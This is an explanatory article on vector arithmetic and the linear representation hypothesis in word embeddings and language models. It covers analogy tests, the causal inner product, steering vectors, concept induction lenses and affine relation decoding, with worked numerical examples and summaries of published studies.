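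To see why, you can split the dot product of "queen" with the target into three parts, as Fournier and colleagues do:

queen · king + (woman − man) · (queen − king) + (woman − man) · king

The first part measures how similar "king" and "queen" are. The second measures whether the two offsets agree, which the test is supposed to detect. The third doesn't involve "queen", so it's the same for every candidate. On BATS with word2vec vectors, the first part is the largest on average. The second is positive for every relation but almost always smaller than the first.

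Similarity is still relevant. If "king" and "queen" differed only in gender, they would be alike in every other respect, so a parallelogram would lead you to expect some closeness between them. But two words can be close without sharing an offset with any other pair.

Rogers and colleagues looked for "remarry" by starting from "marry" and adding the offset from each of ten other pairs, such as "tell" and "retell". The distance between "marry" and "remarry" was the same each time, yet only the offset from "apply" to "reapply" gave the right answer. The others gave words such as "fiancée", "betrothed" and "marrying", which often beat "remarry" by a narrow margin. Rogers and colleagues argue that better training text wouldn't fully solve this, because there's no reason for "re-" to change the words that appear around every verb by the same amount.

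### Other ways to use the same vectors

A wrong answer could be the fault of the scoring rule instead of the vectors. Levy and Goldberg proposed multiplying the similarities instead of adding them, so that a candidate x scores

cos(x, king) · cos(x, woman) / cos(x, man)

This helps only slightly. Linzen found an average gain of three percentage points on the older test, and Rogers and colleagues found an increase from 26.1% to 26.7% on BATS. Choosing the word whose offset from "king" is most nearly parallel to woman − man, regardless of distance, is much less accurate. Drozd and colleagues report that this rule lowers GloVe's score on the older test from 79.6% to 33.5%.

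Averaging the offset over dozens of pairs, as researchers do when they make a steering vector, is more useful. A single pair has its own quirks (Queen is also a band), and many of these should cancel in the average. Drozd and colleagues computed an average offset from nearly all the pairs in each relation and tested it on the pairs they had left out. On BATS, this raised GloVe's accuracy from 28.1% to 34.4%. The gain was concentrated in facts about the world, where accuracy rose from 31.5% to 44.8%, while for relations between meanings it rose only from 10.9% to 13.0%. If noise in individual pairs were the main problem, you would expect averaging to help more than this.

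Drozd and colleagues did better with LRCos, which trains a linear classifier to recognise the kind of word that could be an answer, such as a capital city. Each candidate's score is the probability that it belongs to this class multiplied by its cosine with the starting word. For France, the method looks for a word that is likely to be a capital and close to France, rather than the word closest to France + Tokyo − Japan. With word2vec vectors, this raised accuracy on word formation from 11.2% to 45.6%. Rogers and colleagues found that LRCos scored about 44% on BATS as a whole, whether or not they excluded the input words.

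LRCos shows that embeddings contain information that vector arithmetic fails to retrieve. But LRCos doesn't use an offset, so its success is not evidence that the relation is a constant shift. It works best when the answers form a recognisable class, which synonyms do not, and it still works much better for close pairs.

### The homemaker analogy

In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" to draw attention to gender bias in embeddings. Many people took it as proof that the vectors encoded a stereotype. Malvina Nissim, Rik van Noord and Rob van der Goot objected in *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2020) that the method could not return its input words. With "computer programmer" excluded, the query has to return a different word, and the difference can look like bias. The same rule prevents the method from producing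 the analogy in their subtitle, "Man is to Doctor as Woman is to Doctor".

Without the exclusion rule, "homemaker" would probably have ranked below "computer programmer". Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, report that in the word2vec vectors trained on Google News, the cosine is 0.77 between "man" and "woman" and 0.50 between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". With vectors of length 1, the offsets within these two pairs therefore have lengths of about 0.68 and 1. For "homemaker" to be closer to the target than "computer programmer", the cosine between the two offsets would have to exceed 0.74. Even among ten pairs of explicitly gendered words, such as she/he and mother/father, the average cosine between offsets is only 0.5.

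Zhang and colleagues attribute the analogy to word similarity. A cosine of 0.50 is high, since random pairs of words average 0.13. They applied the man-woman offset to 550 word pairs from the older test, leaving out the family category, to show that it can produce answers unrelated to gender. The offset gave the expected word for 22% of the pairs, including 76% of the plurals. For example, it completed "man is to apple as woman is to" with "apples".

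This is a good reason not to treat a single analogy as a measurement of bias. It doesn't fully explain why the query returned "homemaker" rather than another neighbour of "computer programmer", since the offset might have changed the order of the neighbours even though it was too weak to rank "homemaker" above the input word. Linzen's baseline would test this by running the search without the offset and checking whether "homemaker" drops. Zhang and colleagues claim only that these methods are unreliable ways to detect bias, not that embeddings are free of it.

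### Measuring the offsets directly

Fournier and colleagues recommend abandoning the nearest-word test and comparing the offsets directly. One measure, which they call the offset concentration score, is the average cosine between the offsets of all pairs in a relation. For the country–capital relation, this score can be high even if the embedding doesn't record which capital belongs to which country.

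Suppose France is at (0, 1), China at (0, −1), Paris at (10, −1) and Beijing at (10, 1). The offsets from country to capital are (10, −2) and (10, 2), and their cosine is 0.92. The cosine is high only because the countries are in one region and the capitals in another, so it isn't evidence of a consistent relation between each country and its own capital. If you match France with Beijing and China with Paris, both offsets are (10, 0) and the cosine rises to 1.

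Schluter makes a similar objection to the familiar plots in which lines from countries to their capitals look parallel. These plots flatten hundreds of dimensions into two, usually by keeping the directions in which the plotted points vary most. If the words form two clusters, the lines will run from one cluster to the other however the words are paired.

Fournier and colleagues therefore compare true country-capital pairs with shuffled ones. They keep the countries in place, reassign the capitals at random 50 times, and compute the cosines between offsets each time. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the true pairs is higher than one from the shuffled pairs. A score of 0.5 means the correct matching makes no difference, and 1 means the true offsets are always more parallel. By this measure, several standard embeddings encode relations from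 BATS, although concentration may explain part of their success on analogy questions.

The evidence for a shared offset is strongest for inflections, particularly superlatives, where close neighbours can't explain the accuracy. Accuracy is also high for capitals, but Linzen's results suggest that close neighbours contribute a good deal to it. There is much less evidence for synonyms, parts and wholes, or most prefixes and suffixes. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) compared the parallelogram model with people's judgements of how similar two relations are, and also found that the match varied by relation. A relation without a shared offset may still follow some other rule, such as a rotation.

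Gender falls in between. The offsets of the ten gendered pairs have an average cosine of 0.5 with each other, far above the average of 0.00 (standard deviation 0.09) for offsets between random words. But two offsets with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, and if they have the same length, the interaction term is as long as they are. So the pair you use to define the gender direction matters. Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions by their dot products with each pair's offset, and only about a quarter came out on the same side for all ten pairs. "Surgeon", for example, came out male with she/he but female with woman/man.

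## When does a language model represent a concept as a direction?

For large language models, the question is about activations rather than word embeddings. Researchers use "linear representation hypothesis" for several claims about activations, which Yao, Li and Liu (2026) describe as a family in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Three of these claims come up constantly.

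One is the constant offset. Changing a concept moves the activation by the same vector every time, so the interaction term is zero. Another is linear readability, which means that a linear probe can recover the concept. There is a vector w and a number b such that w · h + b is positive when the concept is present in the activation h and negative when it is absent. The last is that every activation is a sum of feature directions,

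h = b + x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + x₃f₃ + …

where each f is the direction for one feature, each x is how strongly that feature is present, and b is now a fixed vector.

The invented example with the moved queen shows that some of these claims can be true when others are false. Man was at (1, 1), woman at (1, 3), king at (4, 1) and queen at (4.5, 2.5). A probe that checks whether the second coordinate is above 2 sorts all four words correctly by gender, so gender is linearly readable even though the two offsets differ. The four vectors are also sums of feature directions if you allow a separate feature for being a queen, with the direction (0.5, −0.5), which is the interaction term. You can always add another feature like this, so even if activations are sums of directions, king − man + woman may not give queen.

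### More features than dimensions

Lee and colleagues credit the current popularity of the term to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues claimed that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The paper's title refers to a difficulty with this idea, which is that a space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that.

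The superposition hypothesis is that networks get around this limit by using directions that are almost at right angles. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes the drawback as some interference between features. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, or 0.016 for an activation with 4,096 entries. The number of directions that fit at nearly right angles grows exponentially with d.

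Interference also means that the best vector for reading a feature can differ from the vector that represents it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". Suppose the network adds (1, 0) to the activation for cat and (0.6, 0.8) for happy. If you detect cats by taking the dot product with (1, 0), a happy text with no cat scores 0.6. The vector (1, −0.75) works better because its dot product is 1 with the cat vector and 0 with the happy one. Similarly, you can detect happy with (0, 1.25), whose dot product is 1 with the happy vector and 0 with the cat one.

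With two features in two dimensions, this removes all the interference. When there are more features than dimensions, no set of probes can remove it for every mixture, so probes work best when only a few features are present at once.

Claims also differ on how many features are directions. In 2024, Lewis Smith distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. Lee and colleagues cite several findings as evidence against the strong version, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. They find the weak version harder to deal with, because its defenders can answer any single failure by saying that the feature in question wasn't one of the "some". The weak version also doesn't help much with steering a model, since knowing that some concepts are directions doesn't tell you whether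 a particular concept, such as politeness, is one.

### From word pairs to theorems

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave exact definitions of the idea that models represent concepts as directions, and worked out how those definitions are related. They define a concept as anything about the output that can change while everything else stays the same, such as its language or the gender of the person it describes. Each concept therefore has counterfactual pairs, such as man and woman or king and queen, which differ only in that concept. Two concepts are "causally separable" if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be both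 French and Russian.

Park and colleagues begin with the unembedding vectors, writing u(w) for the vector of a word w. A concept has a direction g in this space if, for every counterfactual pair, the step from one word to the other is a positive multiple of g. They call this the subspace version of the hypothesis. It is weaker than an exact parallelogram, since the steps must agree in direction but can differ in length. If the step from man to woman is (0, 2) and the step from king to queen is (0, 3), the definition holds even though the interaction term is (0, 1).

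The measurement version, that a linear probe can read the concept, then follows from the softmax function. If the last activation is h,

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king)) = α (h · g)

Here α is a positive number that depends on the word pair. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", you can use h · g to find which one the model gives the higher probability, and the same g works for "roi" and "reine" with a different α. Training a probe on examples would give a somewhat different direction. If most of the French text in the examples were about men, a probe for French could partly track maleness too, but the g for French comes from word pairs that differ only in language.

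The intervention version is about changing the concept by adding a steering vector s to h. This vector must satisfy s · g > 0, so that adding it favours the female word, and s · g′ = 0 for the direction g′ of every concept separable from gender, so that adding it doesn't affect those concepts. Adding cs to h then changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by cα(s · g) for any h.

Finding s directly requires pairs of contexts that differ only in what they imply about gender, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Park and colleagues say such pairs are hard to find, so they looked for a way to compute s from the word pairs.

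### The causal inner product

The reading direction g can't simply double as s. To convert one into the other, you need to know which directions count as being at right angles, and training doesn't settle that. Take two invented versions of the same four-word model:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| roi | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| queen | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

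If every activation (p, q) in version 1 becomes (p, q − p) in version 2, the scores and predictions are the same. But the angle between the gender step and the French step is 90 degrees in version 1 and 45 in version 2. Training rewards only good predictions, so it favors neither version. In version 2, adding the gender step (1, 1) to an activation would also make French words more likely.

Park and colleagues' solution is to choose a measure of angle under which causally separable concepts are always at right angles. They call it the causal inner product, and the form they use is

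⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much each entry varies across the vocabulary and how the entries vary together. The formula rests on the assumption that if you pick a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French tells you almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

In version 2, C is proportional to the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), whose inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The causal inner product of the French step (1, 0) and the gender step (1, 1) is therefore 0, as it should be. The same matrix gives the steering vector:

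s = C⁻¹ g

The steering vector for gender is (0, 1). Its dot product is 1 with the gender step and 0 with the French step, so adding it changes gender but not language. A set of word pairs and the model's unembedding vectors are therefore enough to build both a probe and a steering vector.

Other formulas also fit the requirements, because the theory leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing them.

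### Tests on Llama 2

They tried this on the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. The 27 concepts they used were 22 relations from BATS, four pairs of languages, and how common a word is ("bad" against "terrible"). For each concept, they averaged the steps of all the pairs but one and checked how closely the remaining pair's step matched the direction of that average. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the match was much closer than it was for steps between 100,000 random pairs of words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, which also shows little sign of a shared offset in word embeddings.

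Under the causal inner product, the directions for most pairs of different concepts were nearly perpendicular. The ten verb concepts and the four language pairs were exceptions. Some of this overlap is unavoidable because the steps from "walk" to "walks" and from "walk" to "walked" start at the same vector.

The direction from French to Spanish words also distinguished the model's activations on random passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. As the theory predicts, the gender direction didn't distinguish them.

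Park and colleagues tested steering by adding the gender vector to the last activation on prompts that lead naturally to "king", such as "Long live the". This raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but barely changed the log-odds of "King" over "king". With the prompt "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "Queen" at a strength of 0.1 and to "queen" at 0.2. By 0.4, "king" was no longer among the five most likely words.

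The steering result mostly repeats the finding that the word steps line up. Because the vector is added to the last activation, the change in the log-odds is just the dot product of the steering vector with u(queen) − u(king), which you could compute without running the model on any text. The result doesn't show that the model relies on a gender direction when it computes its predictions. The Wikipedia test is more informative, because those activations weren't used to build the direction.

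### Made-up concepts are at right angles too

Many concepts have no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to such concepts, for example being an animal, by representing each as a vector with a definite length. The vectors for a set of categories form the corners of a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. The theory also predicts that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". Park and colleagues tested these predictions on the language models Gemma and Llama 3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

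Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on nonsense categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories also produced right angles and polytopes, and the animal categories still did so after random numbers replaced the trained unembedding vectors. Words for joy scored around zero along the sadness direction, although you would expect opposites to score below zero.

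Part of the explanation is that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. The causal inner product strengthens the effect because multiplying by C⁻¹ removes the correlations between the entries of the unembedding vectors, which pushes the words' vectors apart. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, the vectors could be exactly at right angles, and the predictions would hold even for arbitrary categories. Real models have more words than dimensions, so the predictions hold only approximately. Golechha and colleagues conclude that right angles are evidence of learned structure only if the inner products are clearly smaller than 1/√d.

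Lee and colleagues find a similar problem with comparing "animal" to a random vector r. In high dimensions, "mammal" is nearly at right angles to r, so the dot product of mammal − r with r is about −|r|², which is far from zero whether or not the model represents hierarchies.

These objections do not weaken the other main finding, that the steps for different word pairs line up. Random steps in a high-dimensional space would be nearly at right angles to each other, so high dimensions make it less likely that the steps line up by chance. The evidence that Llama 2 has a gender direction among its unembedding vectors is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has learned to keep gender separate from other concepts.

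The definitions also limit which concepts the theory covers. Golechha and colleagues point out that no pair of single words differs only in sycophancy or truthfulness, the kinds of concept people most want to steer. The theorems apply only to the last layer, where the scores are dot products with the activation. Park and colleagues say they don't address intermediate layers, where researchers usually add steering vectors.

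### Why training might line up the steps

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, explain how next-word prediction could produce parallel steps. In their simplified model of language, each word is a combination of yes-or-no concepts. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves the others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word could be "king" or "queen".

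Suppose that the odds of female against male are the same in every context that leaves gender open, and the same for every pair of words that differ only in gender. If the network has learned these odds, then for each such context, with last activation h,

h · (u(queen) − u(king)) = h · (u(woman) − u(man))

The interaction term of the four unembedding vectors therefore has a dot product of zero with every such h. This is the same argument from equal ratios, applied to whole contexts instead of neighbouring words. It shows that the steps are parallel within the space those activations span, but they may differ in the remaining directions. The condition holds if the concepts are independent of each other, which is a strong assumption for real language.

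Jiang and colleagues' main contribution is an argument about contexts that do fix gender. After a context that requires a female word, the probability of "king" should be almost zero, so the score of "queen" must be far higher than the score of "king". The same applies to "woman" and "man". Training therefore pushes every male-to-female step v towards a large positive dot product with the female context's activation and a large negative one with the male context's activation.

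A small example shows the effect. Let the female context have the activation (1, 0) and the male context (0, 1), and keep both fixed. Give two word pairs the random starting steps (0.3, 0.8) and (−0.5, 0.1), which are close to right angles. Jiang and colleagues use the loss

exp(−v · h_female) + exp(v · h_male)

for each step v. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves v in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, can move it only along (1, 0) and (0, −1). After 1,000 updates of size 1, both steps are close to (6.9, −6.9). The starting differences are still there in part, but they are tiny compared with what training has added.

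Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between the steps approaches 1 in this simplified problem. If the activations can change too, and all the vectors start at right angles with equal lengths, the steps also line up with the difference between the two contexts' activations. The vector used to read the concept then points the same way as the vector used to change it. This could explain why ordinary angles are often meaningful in real models, even though accurate prediction doesn't require them to be.

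They checked this by training small models on randomly generated sets of three to seven concepts that could depend on each other. The average cosine between unembedding steps for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1.00, although the data didn't guarantee that the odds would match. The steps stayed reasonably parallel when the models had fewer dimensions than concepts.

Jiang and colleagues compared Llama 2's activations on translated sentences with the directions from word pairs. The difference between activations on French and Spanish sentences was more similar to the matching word directions than to unrelated ones, but the cosine similarities were much lower than in the simulations. This gives the theory some support, though the proof covers one isolated part of the training problem and, like Park and colleagues' theorems, applies to the last layer.

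### Black and white, or mine and yours

Whether a concept looks linear can depend on how researchers define it. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg studied Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers instead trained probes to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99% at the fourth layer.

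The two descriptions contain the same information once you know whose turn it is:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Current player's piece | black | white |
| Opponent's piece | white | black |

Suppose the network adds one vector for whether a piece belongs to the player to move and another for whose turn it is. The four cases then form a parallelogram, with the two black cases at one pair of opposite corners and the two white cases at the other. For any linear probe, the scores at one pair have the same sum as the scores at the other. A linear probe therefore can't detect black pieces, because it would need positive scores for both black cases and negative scores for both white ones, which would make the sums different.

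Colour in this example depends on the product of two attributes, like the royalty × gender pattern that made the parallelogram fail in word vectors. Someone who tested only for black and white might have wrongly concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly, because of the concept they chose to test.

### Saying exactly what is linear

Lee and colleagues argue that you can't say whether the linear representation hypothesis is true until you specify the model, layer, feature and data. Even "gender" can mean different things. Park and colleagues studied word pairs such as king and queen, while researchers at Anthropic studied gender bias in sentences about nurses. A result about one is not evidence about the other, and it may not hold for the model's successor.

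Under one proposed definition, a feature is linearly represented at a given layer if some affine map Wh + b predicts it from the activations h with an average error no greater than a tolerance ε on the chosen data. Evidence can therefore refute the claim that a feature is linearly represented, and the same feature can meet the definition at one layer but not at another.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might detect the writer's nationality in a model's representations even if that information has no effect on the output. To show that the model uses the information, you have to change the representation and check that the output changes as expected. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that only a non-linear probe can detect.

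A successful probe doesn't automatically give you a steering vector either. In the example with cat and happy, the vector that reads cat is (1, −0.75). If you add it to an activation, the cat reading goes up by 1.56, but the happy reading goes down by 0.94. To raise the cat reading without changing the happy reading, you would add (1, 0) instead.

Yao and colleagues distinguish steps between activations from probes by how each changes when you rewrite a model in different coordinates. If every activation h becomes Ah, a step v between two activations becomes Av, but a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. A step and a probe that are identical in one set of coordinates will usually differ in another. Comparing them by cosine, or adding a probe's weights to an activation, therefore depends on a choice of geometry that papers often leave unstated.

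The same vector can also support different claims depending on how researchers use it. Yao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andy Arditi and colleagues of how chat models refuse requests. Arditi's team added a vector to the activations and also removed the activations' component along that vector. The effect of adding the vector depends on its length, while the effect of removing the component depends only on the vector's direction. Both methods worked, and the team reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept each result but think the combined conclusion goes further than either result supports.

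You could object that training produces one particular network, so its angles and lengths are facts about that network even if other coordinates were possible. Yao and colleagues agree, but they want researchers to show that such facts hold across several training runs before generalizing from them.

### The strength of the middle layers

The theory is about the last layer, but the best results come from the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list studies in which linear probes and steering for sentiment and toxicity work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. The same is true for political perspective. One study of a 28-layer model found that probes and steering both work best at layer 15 for hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. Probes for time and place stop improving about halfway through the layers. Several of the known non-linear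 representations come from the last layer.

Nobody has a good explanation for why information is represented linearly in the middle layers. Other researchers have only suggested why these layers might contain more useful information in general. An early suggestion was that networks tend to learn linear representations because later layers can retrieve the information with little computation, but Lee and colleagues consider this largely speculative. Linearity also seems to depend on how often the relevant words occur together in the training data, at least for relations between a subject and an object.

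## Does the arithmetic work inside language models?

You can do the king − man + woman arithmetic on a language model's activations as well as on word embeddings. It works for some relations, such as countries and their capitals, and works much better if you first remove information irrelevant to the relation. For other relations, no single offset is enough, but an affine map sometimes is.

### What changes from word2vec

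Word2vec has one vector per word, but a language model splits many long words into several tokens. Llama 2, for example, splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". Information about the whole word tends to collect at its last token, so researchers usually use the activation there as the word's vector.

An activation also holds much more than a word's meaning. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) gives the example of "boat", which means a vehicle that floats on water but is also a lower-case singular noun that starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". The activation may encode all of this, along with the token's position and what is likely to come next. When you subtract "Greece" from "Athens", the result includes differences in spelling as well as the difference between a country and its capital.

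Activations depend on context, so you also have to choose a sentence and a layer before running the query. For example, "real" on its own looks like an adjective, but after "You will have to pay in" it probably means Brazil's currency.

### The query on Llama 2

Feucht and colleagues used the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They put the same phrase before every word in a relation, such as "She travelled to" for capitals. They took the activations at the last tokens of "Athens", "Greece" and "China", computed Athens − Greece + China, and checked whether the nearest vector was the one for "Beijing".

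The search covered only the words in that relation's list, which made it easier than searching the whole vocabulary. But it seems to have allowed the input words as answers, since many of the wrong answers were input words. The raw activations gave the right capital 47% of the time.

Feucht and colleagues suspect that irrelevant information gets in the way. To see how it could, take the four words that formed a perfect parallelogram in the first invented example and add a third coordinate for spelling:

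| | Royalty | Femaleness | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| woman | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| king | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| queen | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Now king − man + woman is (4, 3, 0). This is 4 away from queen but only 3.6 away from king, so the query returns "king". If you drop the third coordinate, which represents spelling, the result equals queen. In a real activation, spelling doesn't have its own coordinate, so you need another way to find out what to drop.

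### Heads that copy meanings

Feucht and colleagues found one by using the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between positions. An earlier paper, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), had identified two kinds of head that help a model repeat text. Token induction heads copy the next token exactly, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. The term "dual route" comes from research on reading. After a brain injury, one patient read "canary" as "parrot", which suggests that he could get at the word's meaning but not its letters.

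To find concept induction heads, the researchers gave a model random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which is made up of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". They then repeated the random tokens and added "w", so the model could work out that "ax" came next. In a second prompt, they changed the first half so that the model could no longer use it to predict "ax". They took one head's output from the first prompt, at the position just before the final "w", and put it into the second. If this made "ax" more likely, the head was carrying information about more than the next token, which was "w". For token induction heads, they used random tokens instead of a word and measured the effect on the next token.

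The two kinds of head do different jobs. Disabling the strongest concept induction heads in Llama 2 made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Disabling token induction heads impaired copying more than those other tasks. With 32 of them disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied word for word. The results were similar in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 but less clear in Pythia.

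Each head has two matrices, V and O. When it reads from a position with activation x, it adds a multiple of OVx to the activation at the position it writes to, so the product OV determines which information it copies. Adding up these products for 80 concept induction heads gives a matrix called the concept lens:

L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

The token lens is the same sum taken over 80 token induction heads. To use a lens, you multiply every word's activation by L before running the query. Because L is linear, this also multiplies the interaction term by L. The arithmetic improves if L shrinks the interaction term more than it shrinks the differences between words.

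### Accuracy by relation

The concept lens raised accuracy on capitals from 47% to 80%, which is about Llama 2's accuracy when it is given five examples and asked for the answer directly. The concept lens also did best on family words such as "uncle" and "aunt".

The token lens did best on many relations that change a word's spelling. For pairs such as "code" and "coding", Feucht and colleagues report about 80% accuracy with the token lens and 30% with raw activations. Plural nouns worked with either lens, but verb forms such as "search" and "searches" worked only with the token lens, perhaps because the ending marks agreement rather than meaning. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither lens beat a matrix built from all the model's attention heads, so choosing particular heads didn't help.

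The arithmetic failed on opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely", as you would expect, because the relation holds in both directions, as it does for synonyms. It also failed on many relations in which several words share an answer. Without the phrase before each word, accuracy was much lower on currencies but slightly higher on well-known capitals.

Each lens uses all 4,096 dimensions of the activation, although the paper's title refers to subspaces. But when Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest directions of a lens, accuracy stayed about the same on the relations they tested, so the arithmetic seems to require at most a sixteenth of the dimensions.

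The heads came from an experiment on copying, not analogies, so the lenses are unlikely to work only because someone fitted them to the answers. This is good evidence that parts of Llama 2 read a consistent country-capital offset. But adding Athens − Greece to the raw activation for "China" might not make the model write "Beijing", because the model's later layers receive the whole activation, including the interfering information that the lens removes.

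### An offset that the model adds itself

Two years earlier, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, had looked for offsets in the model's own computation. They studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters, focusing on capital cities, past tenses and uppercasing (their term for capitalising a word's first letter).

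After the attention heads, each transformer layer has a feedforward network, which works on each position separately. The layer adds this network's output o to the activation x, giving x + o. The researchers applied the unembedding vectors to the activation after every layer and noted which token scored highest. When they asked GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, for the capital of Poland, the top token was "Poland" at layers 15 to 18. Adding the feedforward output at layer 19 changed it to "Warsaw", which remained the top token in the later layers.

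This output could be specific to Poland, because a feedforward network is non-linear and can produce a different o for every x. To find out, the researchers saved the vector and used it in a text that had nothing to do with capitals, which repeated the words "table mug free China". Normally the model would continue with "China". They replaced the feedforward outputs in the last six layers with the saved vector and checked whether the model now predicted "Beijing". They did the same for the other two tasks, again taking each vector from a single example:

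| Task | Expected word came first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 21.3% | 37% |
| Uppercasing | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

The text contained no hint of the task, so the change in the prediction must have come from the intervention. On average, the correct capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd, and the correct past tense of regular verbs from about 7th to 3rd. Adding the vector therefore usually raises the rank of the correct answer, but seldom to first place, except for uppercasing. Subtracting the uppercasing vector made first letters lower-case, as you would expect if uppercasing were a direction.

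The method only partly carried over to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. It worked well for uppercasing, but its effects on capital cities and past tenses were weaker. Merullo and colleagues also found no sign of the mechanism in relations that aren't one-to-one, where arithmetic on word embeddings tends to fail too.

The mechanism also doesn't seem to matter when the answer is already in the prompt. The researchers removed 24 feedforward networks from BLOOM, the largest model they studied. Accuracy fell to 1% when the model had to turn "brown" into "Brown", but it dropped by only 17% when the model could copy "brown" unchanged.

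Feucht and colleagues speculate that the feedforward vector for capitals is the same one they get from Athens − Greece with the concept lens, but they haven't tested this.

### Relations that need a matrix

A single offset can't represent a relation in which many subjects share an answer, such as which instrument a musician plays. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried a more flexible rule. Given the text "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the activation at the end of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and let o be the last activation before the model predicts "trumpet". The model computes o from s in many non-linear steps, which we can write as o = F(s). Hernandez and colleagues asked whether a single affine map could replace these steps for every musician:

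o ≈ Ws + b

They get W from the model's derivatives. For a given subject sᵢ, the Jacobian Jᵢ is a matrix that records how much each entry of o changes when you change each entry of s slightly. For subjects close to sᵢ,

F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

Averaging this over eight subjects gives

W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of [F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

In practice, this W underestimates how much o changes, so they multiply it by a constant, which was 2.25 in one of their GPT-J experiments. You can treat the constant as part of W.

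The map moves s by

o − s ≈ (W − I)s + b

where I is now the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. If W = I, the shift is b for every subject, as in the king-queen arithmetic. Otherwise it generally depends on s. W can also discard the differences between two trumpet players, so that both lead to "trumpet".

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the matrix was necessary by also trying s + b, where b was the average of o − s. This did worse than the affine map for all four types of relation they tested: facts, common sense, grammar and word meaning, and social biases. The comparison slightly disadvantages the constant shift, because s comes from a middle layer and o from the last layer. The middle layers could have a consistent offset from musicians to instruments even if the last layer represents instruments differently.

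### Which relations fit

In 48% of the 47 relations, the affine map gave the same answer as GPT-J for most subjects. Hernandez and colleagues counted only subjects for which the model was correct, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures. For example, GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The map did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at one layer.

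They also used the map in reverse to change what the model predicts. If o′ is the last activation for Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar, the change to make to the activation for Miles Davis is

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

They used an approximate inverse because the exact one is unstable. For the relations they plotted, this edit worked about as well as replacing the whole activation with the one for Cat Stevens. For almost all relations, editing succeeded more often than the map predicted the model's answer. The edit depends on o, so you would need a different one for a pianist than for a trumpeter.

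The layer also matters. The map from athletes to their sports works from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J, then suddenly gets much worse. This may be because the later layers replace information about the athlete with information needed to predict the next word. When the sport came immediately after the athlete's name, the map kept improving in the later layers.

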